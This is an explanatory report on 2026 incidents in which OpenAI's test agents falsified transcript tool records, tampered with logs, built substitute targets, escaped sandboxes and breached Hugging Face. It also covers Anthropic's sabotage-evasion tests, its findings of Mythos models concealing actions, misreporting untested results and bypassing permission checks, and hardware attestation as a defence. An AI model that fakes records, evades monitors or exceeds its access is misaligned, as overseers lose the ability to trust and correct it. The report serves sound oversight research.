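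The agents' main lines of work differed in what they could have achieved against the scorer that the agents imagined:

| What agents tried | Could it fake a legitimate success? | Could it hide that an agent had already seen the flag? | Result by 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting an easier target | Yes | No | Many built, none seen in use |
| Falsifying new transcript entries | Yes | No | Small tests in at least 96 transcripts |
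| Rewriting earlier entries | Yes | Yes | No success found |
| Interfering with the scoring itself | Yes | Yes | No general method found |

### Easier targets that nobody saw in use

A substitute target is a mock service that behaves like the original program, except that the specified flaw really does lead to the flag. If the test had used one, the transcript could have misled the scorer even if every line was accurate. The agent would have carried out a real attack through the specified flaw, but on the substitute instead of the original program. To detect this, a monitor would have to check which program was running, because reading the transcript more carefully would not help.

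Wijk and colleagues found that agents had built easier versions of many targets. The agents also seem to have placed some of these in an internal store from which OpenAI's research machines fetched software, to get the test to load them instead of the originals. Several agents risked failing their own tasks to try this, sometimes under pressure from other agents. Wijk and colleagues never saw it work, and they think it may have had no chance because the test might never have fetched its targets from that store.

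OpenAI took the possibility more seriously. It confirmed that a substitute had replaced a trusted program in the store, and it believes a newly started target could have loaded the substitute automatically. But it found no evidence that any machine had loaded or run it.

OpenAI's timeline also records that on 19 July, outside the dates that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent took control of the points through which other agents were connecting to its live target. Whoever controls those points can decide what answers come back, so this was closer to a working false view than any of the substitutions before 13 July. However, the timeline records no false answers. It lists a captured flag about half an hour later, which OpenAI describes as a solution to the intended challenge.

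### False tool records in 96 transcripts

A tool record is the part of a transcript that shows an agent's command and the result that came back. In at least 96 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found tool records that did not match what the machine had done. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

All the false records they found were small tests like this one, and easy to spot. They also looked for transcripts in which an agent had falsified many records for a larger purpose, such as faking a capture of the flag, and found none. Some agents had considered this, though. One asked whether the technique could fake a capture, and the agent that had shared it replied that it could, but advised against trying yet. Many others were unsure that the technique would work. The tests were also risky, and some agents seem to have crashed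 their own machines or lost the use of their tools.

The technique had two weaknesses that would help a monitor. An agent had to set it up through actions that appeared in its transcript, and the agent could read the result of a hidden command only if that result appeared there too. A monitor that read the whole transcript could therefore have noticed the setup and distrusted the later entries, though it could not have used those entries to work out what the machine had really done. A monitor that checked only the step where the flag appeared would have been easier to fool.

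False records of this kind affected only new entries, so they could not help an agent that had already seen its flag. Some poisoned agents edited or deleted the logs they could reach, though they usually doubted it would matter. The edits did not change the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, because a separate mechanism had produced them. This is the basic reason for keeping logs out of an agent's reach.

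OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. But the transcripts it gave the investigators contained the false results, and the investigators guess that a scoring model would have read those same transcripts if OpenAI had used one. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors rely on some other record, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to rewrite old entries. The discrepancy remains because the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their remit.

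### Seven per cent of which agents?

Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI had selected in two overlapping sets. OpenAI found about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, and 1,196 by searching the ExploitGym runs of 7 to 13 July for traces of the main message board. Of those 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The sample is a nearly complete record of the message board. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and had an AI model look for the origin of each. The model traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and most of the other seven to a particular agent. The researchers concluded that the agents in the sample were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

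But the sample does not represent agents in general. The 96 transcripts are 7.4% of the 1,300 in the sample, and nearly all of those agents had found a place where others were sharing tools for falsifying records. If OpenAI launched, hypothetically, 20,000 agents and none outside the sample falsified anything, the rate would be about 0.5%. The true rate could be higher, because Wijk and colleagues did not search the other agents' transcripts.

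At least three of the 96 agents seem to have produced false records on their own, but the technique spread only after another agent shared a version that was easy to reuse. The figure of 96 therefore reflects how widely the technique spread, as well as how willing agents were to use it.

The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board as their tasks got harder and they reasoned more, and it had let some of them reason far more than its products allow. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for Codex. With these, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. The experiments did not measure false records, but they give good reason not to apply the 7% figure to ordinary coding agents.

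Within the sample, though, 7% is probably too low, because the search that found the 96 transcripts missed several known cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board.

### Whom the agents wanted to deceive

At least 20% of the agents in the sample expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates of around 50% used looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agent's stated aim in tampering with its transcript was to trick the automated scorer, and no agent mentioned deceiving a person.

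The agents' treatment of their own reasoning supports this. Wijk and colleagues searched specifically for attempts by the agents to alter their chain of thought and found none, even though anyone with the full transcript could read the agents' plans there. An agent trying to deceive a human investigator would have had good reason to hide those plans too. The agents may have assumed that a scorer would not look at their chain of thought, perhaps because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on it.

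A false record can mislead its readers regardless of what the agent intended. Anyone who opened one of these transcripts would have seen the same false entries as the scorer.

The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. A few submitted malicious files to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions that a person there might have read. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of the agents did so.

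### What the investigators could have missed

Wijk and colleagues nearly missed the false records. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits (at the end of July, on 5 and 6 August, and on 15 and 16 August) and learned only on the third that agents had falsified tool records. Their first search for deception did not detect the falsification, although the records they later found were obvious to a human reader.

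Wijk and colleagues accept that they may have missed subtler falsification, which is designed to be harder to detect. But they argue that the crude tests they saw are far from a false record that leaves no evidence of itself, and that if agents had been making progress towards one, they would expect to have found some cases in between. This argument is reasonable because agents shared most of their work on the message board.

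The argument is weaker for the moment when an agent submitted its answer, when a false record would have been most useful. Wijk and colleagues did not closely study what agents did at that point, and some transcripts were missing their endings. A large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped abruptly at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably before they could submit anything.

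Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator control of the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think important changes to the messages are unlikely, but could not rule them out.

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. No human team could have read them in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided for free.

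The model that Wijk and colleagues used to read the transcripts made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Having an unrelated model reread a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model itself, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

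### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The seven questions it agreed on with Wijk and colleagues did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards had worked, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR's own proposals for such investigations, published on 28 July, the day before the agreement, covered the first and last of those topics. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets.

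Common Dreams quotes two experts who object that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. Their objection does not depend on finding an error in the report. Researchers who need a company's invitation to study its next incident have a reason to soften their criticism of this one.

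Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. They accepted no payment besides the computing credit, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the report. They also say that OpenAI invited them back twice and provided more data at their request, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. Platformer adds that OpenAI did not have to make so many details public.

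The count of 96 transcripts comes from the outside team, while OpenAI's own report mentions tampering only in general terms. But the dates agreed for the investigation excluded the days up to 19 July, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems. If any agent rewrote earlier records, it probably did so then, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

### Three early warnings and a late alarm

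Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes two signs of trouble that OpenAI's staff saw before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and other cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

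OpenAI describes another warning on 5 July, after heavy traffic from agents made the internal software store unavailable. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed two days later. In each case somebody had noticed the activity, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

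Nobody was routinely monitoring the agents' reasoning during these tests. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on its staff's use of coding agents and did not cover research workloads like ExploitGym. OpenAI had also left out protections it uses in its products, including classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests and a second model that reviews risky commands before they run.

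Such monitoring would probably have helped, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI reached that conclusion after studying the incident in detail and gives no false alarm rate for the system.

The cybersecurity tool raised the alarm that led to the discovery at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, over unusual requests about accounts and permissions connected with the software store. Like the firewall in the ROME case, the tool did not rely on the agents' transcripts, so false tool records could not have misled it. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day, it found that Hugging Face, after its own break-in, had already replaced some of the credentials OpenAI's agents had collected. This connected the two investigations.

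Less than three hours after the alarm, agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud account. Axios notes that these included sensor credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. The credentials might have let agents interfere with the sensors, but OpenAI does not report that agents used them.

### The remedies of August 2026

OpenAI announced changes to its security, monitoring, training and incident response. It extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aimed to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. Staff should get an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying action, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It was also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

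OpenAI is also adding sensors to the computers that host agents, setting a common minimum level of monitoring for accounts and networks, and planting tripwires that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Risky code must run inside virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions. The second layer matters because, on 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes.

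OpenAI also plans to train its models to be more honest about their actions and less likely to exploit weaknesses in oversight. It will define what behaviour staff must escalate and who can decide to stop a test. These rules address the failure of 27 June more directly than any new monitoring tool would.

Chain-of-thought monitoring suits agents like these, which wrote down what they were doing. It would be less useful against an agent that falsified a tool record without mentioning it. The new sensors on host computers could provide a second record to compare with the transcript, but OpenAI does not describe routinely comparing the two.

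METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's new internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. Earlier that month, METR had argued that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so developers should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

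## Laboratory tests of sabotage and what they leave unmeasured

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about their plans, so a monitor that read their reasoning would probably have caught them. An agent trying to avoid the monitor's attention would be harder to catch. To find out how much harder, AI developers instruct a model to sabotage a task covertly and count how often a monitor misses the sabotage. Anthropic publishes such results in its system cards, the documents it releases alongside a model to describe that model's abilities and risks.

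### An ordinary task with a harmful one attached

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, describes two tests, both run on Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

In the first test, SHADE-Arena, the agent is told to complete a long ordinary task and a harmful side task without making the monitor suspicious. The monitor is a separate AI model that reads the record of the whole attempt, reasons about it step by step and gives it a suspicion score. The agent succeeds only if it completes the side task and the suspicion score stays below a set threshold. Anthropic calls the share of attempts that meet both conditions the stealth success rate.

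The second test uses part of LinuxArena, which Redwood Research developed with a partner. The agent does software engineering or system administration on a real Linux machine. The side task might be to steal a credential or weaken a firewall rule. Anthropic included this test because it is closer to how its staff use the models.

An agent can fail either test because it could not carry out the sabotage or because the monitor noticed. The stealth success rate combines the two:

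stealth success rate = share of attempts that complete the side task × share of those that the monitor misses

A low rate may therefore reflect a clumsy agent rather than a good monitor.

The rate also depends on the threshold, since a lower threshold catches more sabotage but flags more harmless work. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 harmless tasks a day. If the monitor flags 0.1% of them, staff have 100 to review, but if it flags 5%, they have 5,000. Anthropic's account of the two tests gives neither the threshold nor the false alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how many harmless tasks staff would have to review to get the measured performance.

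### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, included SHADE-Arena and a related test called Minimal-LinuxBench. For the September card, Anthropic switched to a stronger monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, and gave it the prompt the company uses to monitor its internal agents. Anthropic also ran an automated search for the instructions that made agents hardest to detect.

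Because of these changes, a rate from the April card and one from the September card would not be comparable. But Anthropic retested older models under the new conditions, which does allow a comparison:

| Test | Condition | Mythos 5.1's stealth success rate | Compared with earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Monitor cannot read the agent's reasoning | About 25% | Slightly below Mythos Preview |
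| SHADE-Arena | Monitor can read the agent's reasoning | 16–17% | Equal to Mythos Preview, above the others |
| LinuxArena | Agent reasons at length before acting | 13% | Highest |
| LinuxArena | Extended reasoning switched off | About 22% | Highest |

Evasion on SHADE-Arena did not improve between April and September. Small differences between models mean little because the test has only 24 equally weighted tasks. Going from always failing to always succeeding on one task would raise a model's rate by about four percentage points.

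On LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 did better than every model Anthropic compared it with, including Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 only with extended reasoning on, because that model has no setting to turn it off.

In SHADE-Arena, fewer sabotage attempts succeeded when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, which suggests that this access helps. But Mythos 5.1 wrote very little reasoning in this test, even at its maximum setting, and its results hardly changed when Anthropic switched extended reasoning off. Access to reasoning helps a monitor less when the agent can do the work without writing much down. Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

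Anthropic stresses that a large majority of attempts failed in every setting, but many failed because the agent did not complete the side task. On LinuxArena with extended reasoning off, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task in about half of its attempts, and about 22% of all attempts both completed it and escaped detection. The monitor therefore missed about 44% of the completed acts of sabotage (22/50). If a later model completed the side task every time and the monitor did no better, the stealth success rate would double to about 44%, even if the model were no better at hiding its actions.

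### Telling a model to sabotage

These tests measure what a model can do under instruction, not how often it would choose to sabotage anything. The results also depended heavily on the instructions. The automated search raised every model's rate on LinuxArena except that of Claude Sonnet 5, which stayed near zero whatever it was told. Mythos 5.1's rate rose the most.

For each model, Anthropic reports the best result from all the instructions it tried. This is a sensible way to estimate the danger, although the highest of several uncertain measurements tends to be a little too high by chance. Anthropic may also have missed better instructions.

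The results would be too low if a model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic checked 800 transcripts and found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. But 500 of them came from chemical and biological tests and 300 from hacking tests, so the check did not cover the sabotage tests.

The monitor may favour the model it is judging, because both are Claude models. Anthropic tests for this bias by showing a model the same transcript of bad behaviour twice, once attributed to Claude and once to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, which implies that Opus 4.8, the monitor in the sabotage tests, showed no clear bias.

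An AI judge can also distort the record for reasons other than favouritism. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. If a developer relies on such labels, the checking model gives it a false view, even though the agent that produced the transcript has altered nothing.

### Concealment by Mythos Preview

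The April card also documents concealment by Mythos Preview outside the sabotage tests. In one case, the model found a way around its permissions and covered it up. In another, it hid that it had access to the correct answer to a task. Anthropic says that the model rarely misbehaves, but that its skill can make the misbehavior "very concerning".

Anthropic examined both cover-ups as part of its analysis of the model's internal activity, the numbers a neural network calculates as it processes text. In one method described in the September card, a second network describes the activity at a particular word in ordinary language. An AI investigator then looks for discrepancies between these descriptions and what the model wrote.

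In one example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. It told the user which one had won in its test runs, but it had run no tests because it had no tools for running code in that session. The transcript was enough to show that the claim was false. Descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to the passage as an invented account of an experiment, which added evidence that the model knew the claim was false. Such evidence helps distinguish a lie from a mistake, which is often impossible from a transcript alone.

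The same analysis found cases where the model broke a rule, seemed to recognise internally that it was doing so, and described the action as routine. Anthropic does not consider any of these findings a sign of significant misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour its developers did not intend. The investigator worked mainly on transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so the findings do not show how common such behaviour is. The descriptions of the model's internal states can also be wrong, because they are another network's interpretation.

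Models omit information much more often than they attempt these cover-ups. Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were available in the files, for example in a newer version of the software. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time, less often than Mythos Preview did. A user who read only the final message could not tell where the solution came from, though a monitor with the full transcript could.

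### Finding nothing in real use

Anthropic also monitors the models its staff use. It caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no sandbagging, openly malicious actions or long-term evasion of oversight. It had reported similar results for Claude Opus 5.

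When a monitor finds no incidents, how reassuring that is depends on how often it would miss them. If it misses each incident with probability m, and there are n unrelated incidents, it misses all of them with probability mⁿ. With the 44% miss rate from LinuxArena and five incidents, that probability is less than 2%. On these assumptions, finding nothing is fairly good evidence that there were few incidents.

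The assumption is generous, because incidents are usually related. An agent that gets past the monitor once may do so again in the same way. The calculation also requires the monitor to have a record of every incident. If every incident went unrecorded, or left only false records that the monitor could not recognise as false, then m and mⁿ both equal 1 however many incidents there were, and finding nothing would not be evidence that there were none.

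### The transcript is assumed to be true

In LinuxArena the monitor receives the agent's full transcript. The agent can try to make a harmful command look innocent, but the monitor can still read the command. Anthropic's account of the two tests does not describe agents altering the transcript, replacing a service with an imitation, or working in a hidden environment. The stealth success rates therefore apply to a monitor with accurate records. They provide little evidence of how often agents would evade a monitor that has false records, such as the transcripts with invented tool results that OpenAI's agents produced in July.

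The September card also describes an automated audit in which Anthropic put each model through about 4,100 investigations and scored, among other things, how far it tried to get out of its sandbox without permission. When a task was impossible without leaving the sandbox, models tried to get out, but none succeeded during the audit. Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as Opus 5 and significantly better than Mythos 5. In separate testing by an outside partner, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity.

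The audit also scored whether models took harmful actions after deciding that their surroundings were not real, and Mythos 5.1 again did better than Mythos 5. Both scores measure how the agent acts towards its environment. A test of environment integrity would examine the monitor instead. Evaluators would falsify some of its records and measure how often it detected the false ones and how often it wrongly flagged true ones.

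Recent incidents show why such a check is needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Nobody had intended to deceive anyone, but both the models and the evaluators were wrong about the environment.

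Finding the affected runs was difficult as well. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. It had missed another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The larger search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

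Even a search of the transcripts this thorough would miss a connection that left no sign in them, but a network log might have recorded it. A network log could also have revealed the configuration error during the first test, before anyone had to search the transcripts.

### A model that keeps running without safeguards

Anthropic's risk reports assess the danger from all of the company's models, including those it uses only internally. The February 2026 *Risk Report* lists eight pathways by which a model's sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. One is "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running on its developer's systems without the usual safeguards. The report treats this separately from self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to computers outside the developer's control.

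A rogue internal deployment is the pathway closest to the hidden virtual machines that intruders have used. The rogue copy of the AI would have to run where the developer's monitors did not cover it, or appear to them as something else. SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena cannot measure how likely a developer is to find such a copy, because both give the monitor a transcript, which it might never receive from a rogue deployment. As with the intruders' machines, the developer would have to look for computing power and network traffic that approved work did not explain.

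Anthropic's monitoring has caught one kind of behaviour that resembles a small part of this pathway. In very rare cases, Mythos 5.1 started subagents (further agents that do part of its work) with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic does not report that any of these subagents kept running unnoticed, and it believes the model was trying to complete the user's task. The cases suggest that a model can remove a safeguard from another agent without planning to escape control.

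The risk begins before a model's public release. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. Before giving staff access, it held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The August report also covers "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), this model appears to be more powerful than Mythos, but Anthropic does not plan to release it. Internal use is the main source of risk for a model like that.

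### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage as "very low but not negligible". In April it still called the risk from misaligned models very low, though higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August raised the rating to "low", and the September card repeated it. Anthropic said the incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain about how its models behave.

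The wording of the threat also changed. The February report described sabotage that raises the risk of "catastrophic outcomes". The August report, as quoted in the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, refers to "significantly harmful outcomes", a broader category. Anthropic attributes the higher rating to the incidents, but the new wording makes the two reports slightly harder to compare. Both lists include rogue internal deployment.

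The August report's low rating rests on eight claims, some about the models and others about safeguards. Anthropic thinks the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. Its reasons include experience with earlier models, the way it trained the current ones, and the results of its alignment tests. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

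The difference between "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" matters for monitoring because Anthropic relies more on the model not having the worst kind of misalignment than on catching a model that does. The sabotage tests are relevant to the claim about covert capabilities, and the September results weaken that claim a little, since Mythos 5.1 set a new high on LinuxArena. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

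Some outside critics focus on that second limitation. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested rose in the situations most relevant to losing control of a model, such as shutdown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic measures this awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November, but gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. The objection affects the claim about undiscovered misalignment more than the sabotage results, because in SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena the model has instructions to misbehave.

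In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains more broadly that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then judges small increases in risk without a clear rule, which makes those judgements "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz still tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low for Mythos 5.2, and thinks that most such decisions turn out well. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also credits the company with disclosing alarming information that it did not have to publish, provided it has not left out the worst.

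An outside reviewer would need access to more than the report to test that assumption. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence Anthropic presented supported its conclusions, but could not check that evidence against the company's logs. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. They expect different terms for future work.

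## Proving which software a machine is running

Anthropic's sabotage tests gave the monitor an accurate transcript. In real use, a transcript is only as reliable as the software that wrote it.

Remote attestation is an integrity check that uses evidence from hardware. A chip signs a report of which software a computer has loaded, and a second computer checks the report. Unlike the tests in the Blue Pill dispute, this check does not depend on timing. But it covers only the software in the report, so a machine can pass while a hidden environment runs somewhere else.

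### Recording a start-up in one number

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, often 256 bits. NIST expects that, for the functions it approves, it is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output or two different inputs that produce the same output. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint for software, since changing one character of a program changes its hash. Engineers call the hash of a program its measurement.

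A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that holds secret keys and a small set of registers for measurements. Software cannot simply write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only submit a measurement, which the chip combines with the value already there:

new register value = H(old register value || measurement)

H is the hash function, and || means joining two values end to end.

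In a measured boot, each piece of software measures the next one before starting it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, gives the example of a device whose permanent built-in code measures the bootloader, which starts the operating system. The bootloader then measures the kernel, and the kernel could then measure an application, such as a monitoring program.

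A toy hash function illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose every measurement has two digits, and H divides the joined four-digit number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The bootloader's measurement is 41, the kernel's is 27 and the monitoring program's is 63. On a second machine, someone has replaced the kernel with one whose measurement is 72.

| Software loaded | Register, original kernel | Register, replaced kernel |
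|---|---|---|
| None yet | 00 | 00 |
| Bootloader (41) | H(0041) = 41 | H(0041) = 41 |
| Kernel (27 or 72) | H(4127) = 53 | H(4172) = 01 |
| Monitoring program (63) | H(5363) = 28 | H(0163) = 66 |

Both machines loaded the same monitoring program, but the final values differ because the last step includes the previous step's result. The loading order also affects the final value. If the first machine had loaded the monitoring program before the kernel, the register would have ended at 03.

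The replaced kernel can submit more measurements, but it cannot undo the bootloader's measurement. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of a practical guide to the chip, that the one-way hash prevents this. The kernel would need an input that returns the register to exactly 28. Such an input is easy to find for the toy function, but infeasible to find for a real 256-bit hash.

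Birkholz and colleagues point out that the chip relies on another component to measure the software, so the reliability of every measurement depends on the first code that runs, which nothing has measured. Manufacturers therefore try to make that code impossible or very difficult to change.

Real start-ups involve far more than three steps. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, documentation from an open-source networking project, reproduces the log of an Ubuntu computer that added 136 entries to its registers. The computer also keeps this log because a final register value does not show which entry changed. Someone checking the machine can confirm that nobody has altered the log by recalculating the registers from it and comparing the results with the chip's values.

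The log includes settings as well as programs. According to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*, the bootloader Grub measures every command it executes and the options it passes to the kernel. But the registers omit anything that no component measures. The developers of systemd, which manages start-up on many Linux computers, found that the built-in software of many real machines fails to measure some hardware information as it should, so their bootloader measures that information again.

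Secure boot, which VMware's security team recommended after the MITRE intrusion, refuses to start software that lacks an approved signature. Measured boot instead lets the software start and records it, leaving someone else to decide whether to trust it.

### The signed report and the random challenge

Suppose an agent's machine needs a database password, and the company releases such passwords only to machines running approved software. The check has four steps:

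1. The company's checking service sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The machine's TPM signs the nonce together with its register values, using a key that stays inside the chip.
3. The checking service verifies the signature, the nonce and the measurements.
4. The checking service passes its result to the password store, which decides whether to release the password.

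RFC 9334 calls the agent's machine the attester, the checking service the verifier and the password store the relying party. The verifier also needs the approved measurements, which the software's suppliers can provide, and assurance that the chip's signing key is genuine, which the chip's manufacturer can provide. The company may run the verifier and the password store on the same computer, but letting the agent's machine judge its own report would make the check useless.

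Without the nonce, a machine could save a report made before someone altered its software and present it again afterward. With the nonce, the verifier would reject the old report because it contains an old nonce.

The nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the challenge, but the measurements inside may be much older. A machine that started on 1 March and receives a challenge on 1 June will sign a fresh report about its start-up in March. If an intruder took control of the running kernel in April, the start-up measurements would not change. Likewise, a report covering only start-up would probably have looked the same before and after OpenAI's agents took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes.

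### Attaching the report to an agent's record

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) applies this method to signed records of what an agent did and who authorised it. A signature on such a record shows which key signed it, but not what software was using the key. Sokolov points out that the system supplying the evidence is also the one under suspicion.

The proposed solution ties the record to a TPM report. The software hashes the outcome in the agent's record together with the verifier's nonce, and the TPM includes the result in what it signs. One of the registers also holds a measurement that stands for the AI model. Sokolov tried four cases:

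| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved software and a fresh nonce | Accepted |
| A different measurement in place of the model's | Signature valid, but the mismatch was detected |
| An old report in answer to a new nonce | Rejected as out of date |
| A false outcome attached to a valid report | Rejected |

The second case is the most useful for a monitor, because the agent's record would look normal and only the hardware report would show the change. However, Sokolov did not measure a real model, and points out that some companies leave the model file out of their measurements, in which case the report cannot show which model ran.

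The experiment used a TPM emulated in software, so it tested the procedure but provides no evidence about real hardware. Sokolov acknowledges that the verifier also did not check whether a manufacturer had certified the signing key. That check is essential for detecting a simulated machine, because whoever simulates a computer can also simulate its TPM. An emulated TPM can perform the same calculations as a real one, but it should not have a key that a hardware manufacturer has certified.

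### Virtual machines and containers

A virtual machine can have a virtual TPM, which records the guest's start-up in the same way a physical TPM records a physical machine's. If the hypervisor provides the virtual TPM, it can also falsify those records, so the guest's report is only as reliable as the layers below the guest. In that case, the verifier also needs a report on the hypervisor.

Confidential computing reduces this dependence. The processor encrypts the guest's memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it, measures what the guest contains at launch, and signs a report with its own key. AMD and Intel sell server processors that can do this for whole virtual machines. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% said their organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% said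 they were testing it.

The encryption that protects a guest from a dishonest host also prevents an honest host from inspecting the guest's memory. Sensors beneath a confidential virtual machine therefore cannot see an agent inside it. The agent's monitor would have to run inside the guest, and the verifier would have to confirm that the approved monitor was among the software loaded.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) built such a system, Omega, and describe it in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*. The processor measures a small supervising program that runs at the guest's highest privilege level and contains a virtual TPM. This program and the layers above it measure the rest of the platform, and Omega later adds measurements of the agent's code, its model and the policy that limits its actions. Agents run at the lowest privilege level, where they cannot alter the virtual TPM and can reach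 the network only through the platform. At the end of a task, the user receives a report covering these components, the user's request and the result.

Containers usually start from an image, a package containing a program and the files it needs. A developer can sign the image, and a computer can be set to run only images with an approved signature. The signature shows who approved the image and that nobody has changed it since, but not that a particular machine ran it or what the program downloaded afterwards. Because containers share the host's kernel, a verifier must also know which kernel the host loaded.

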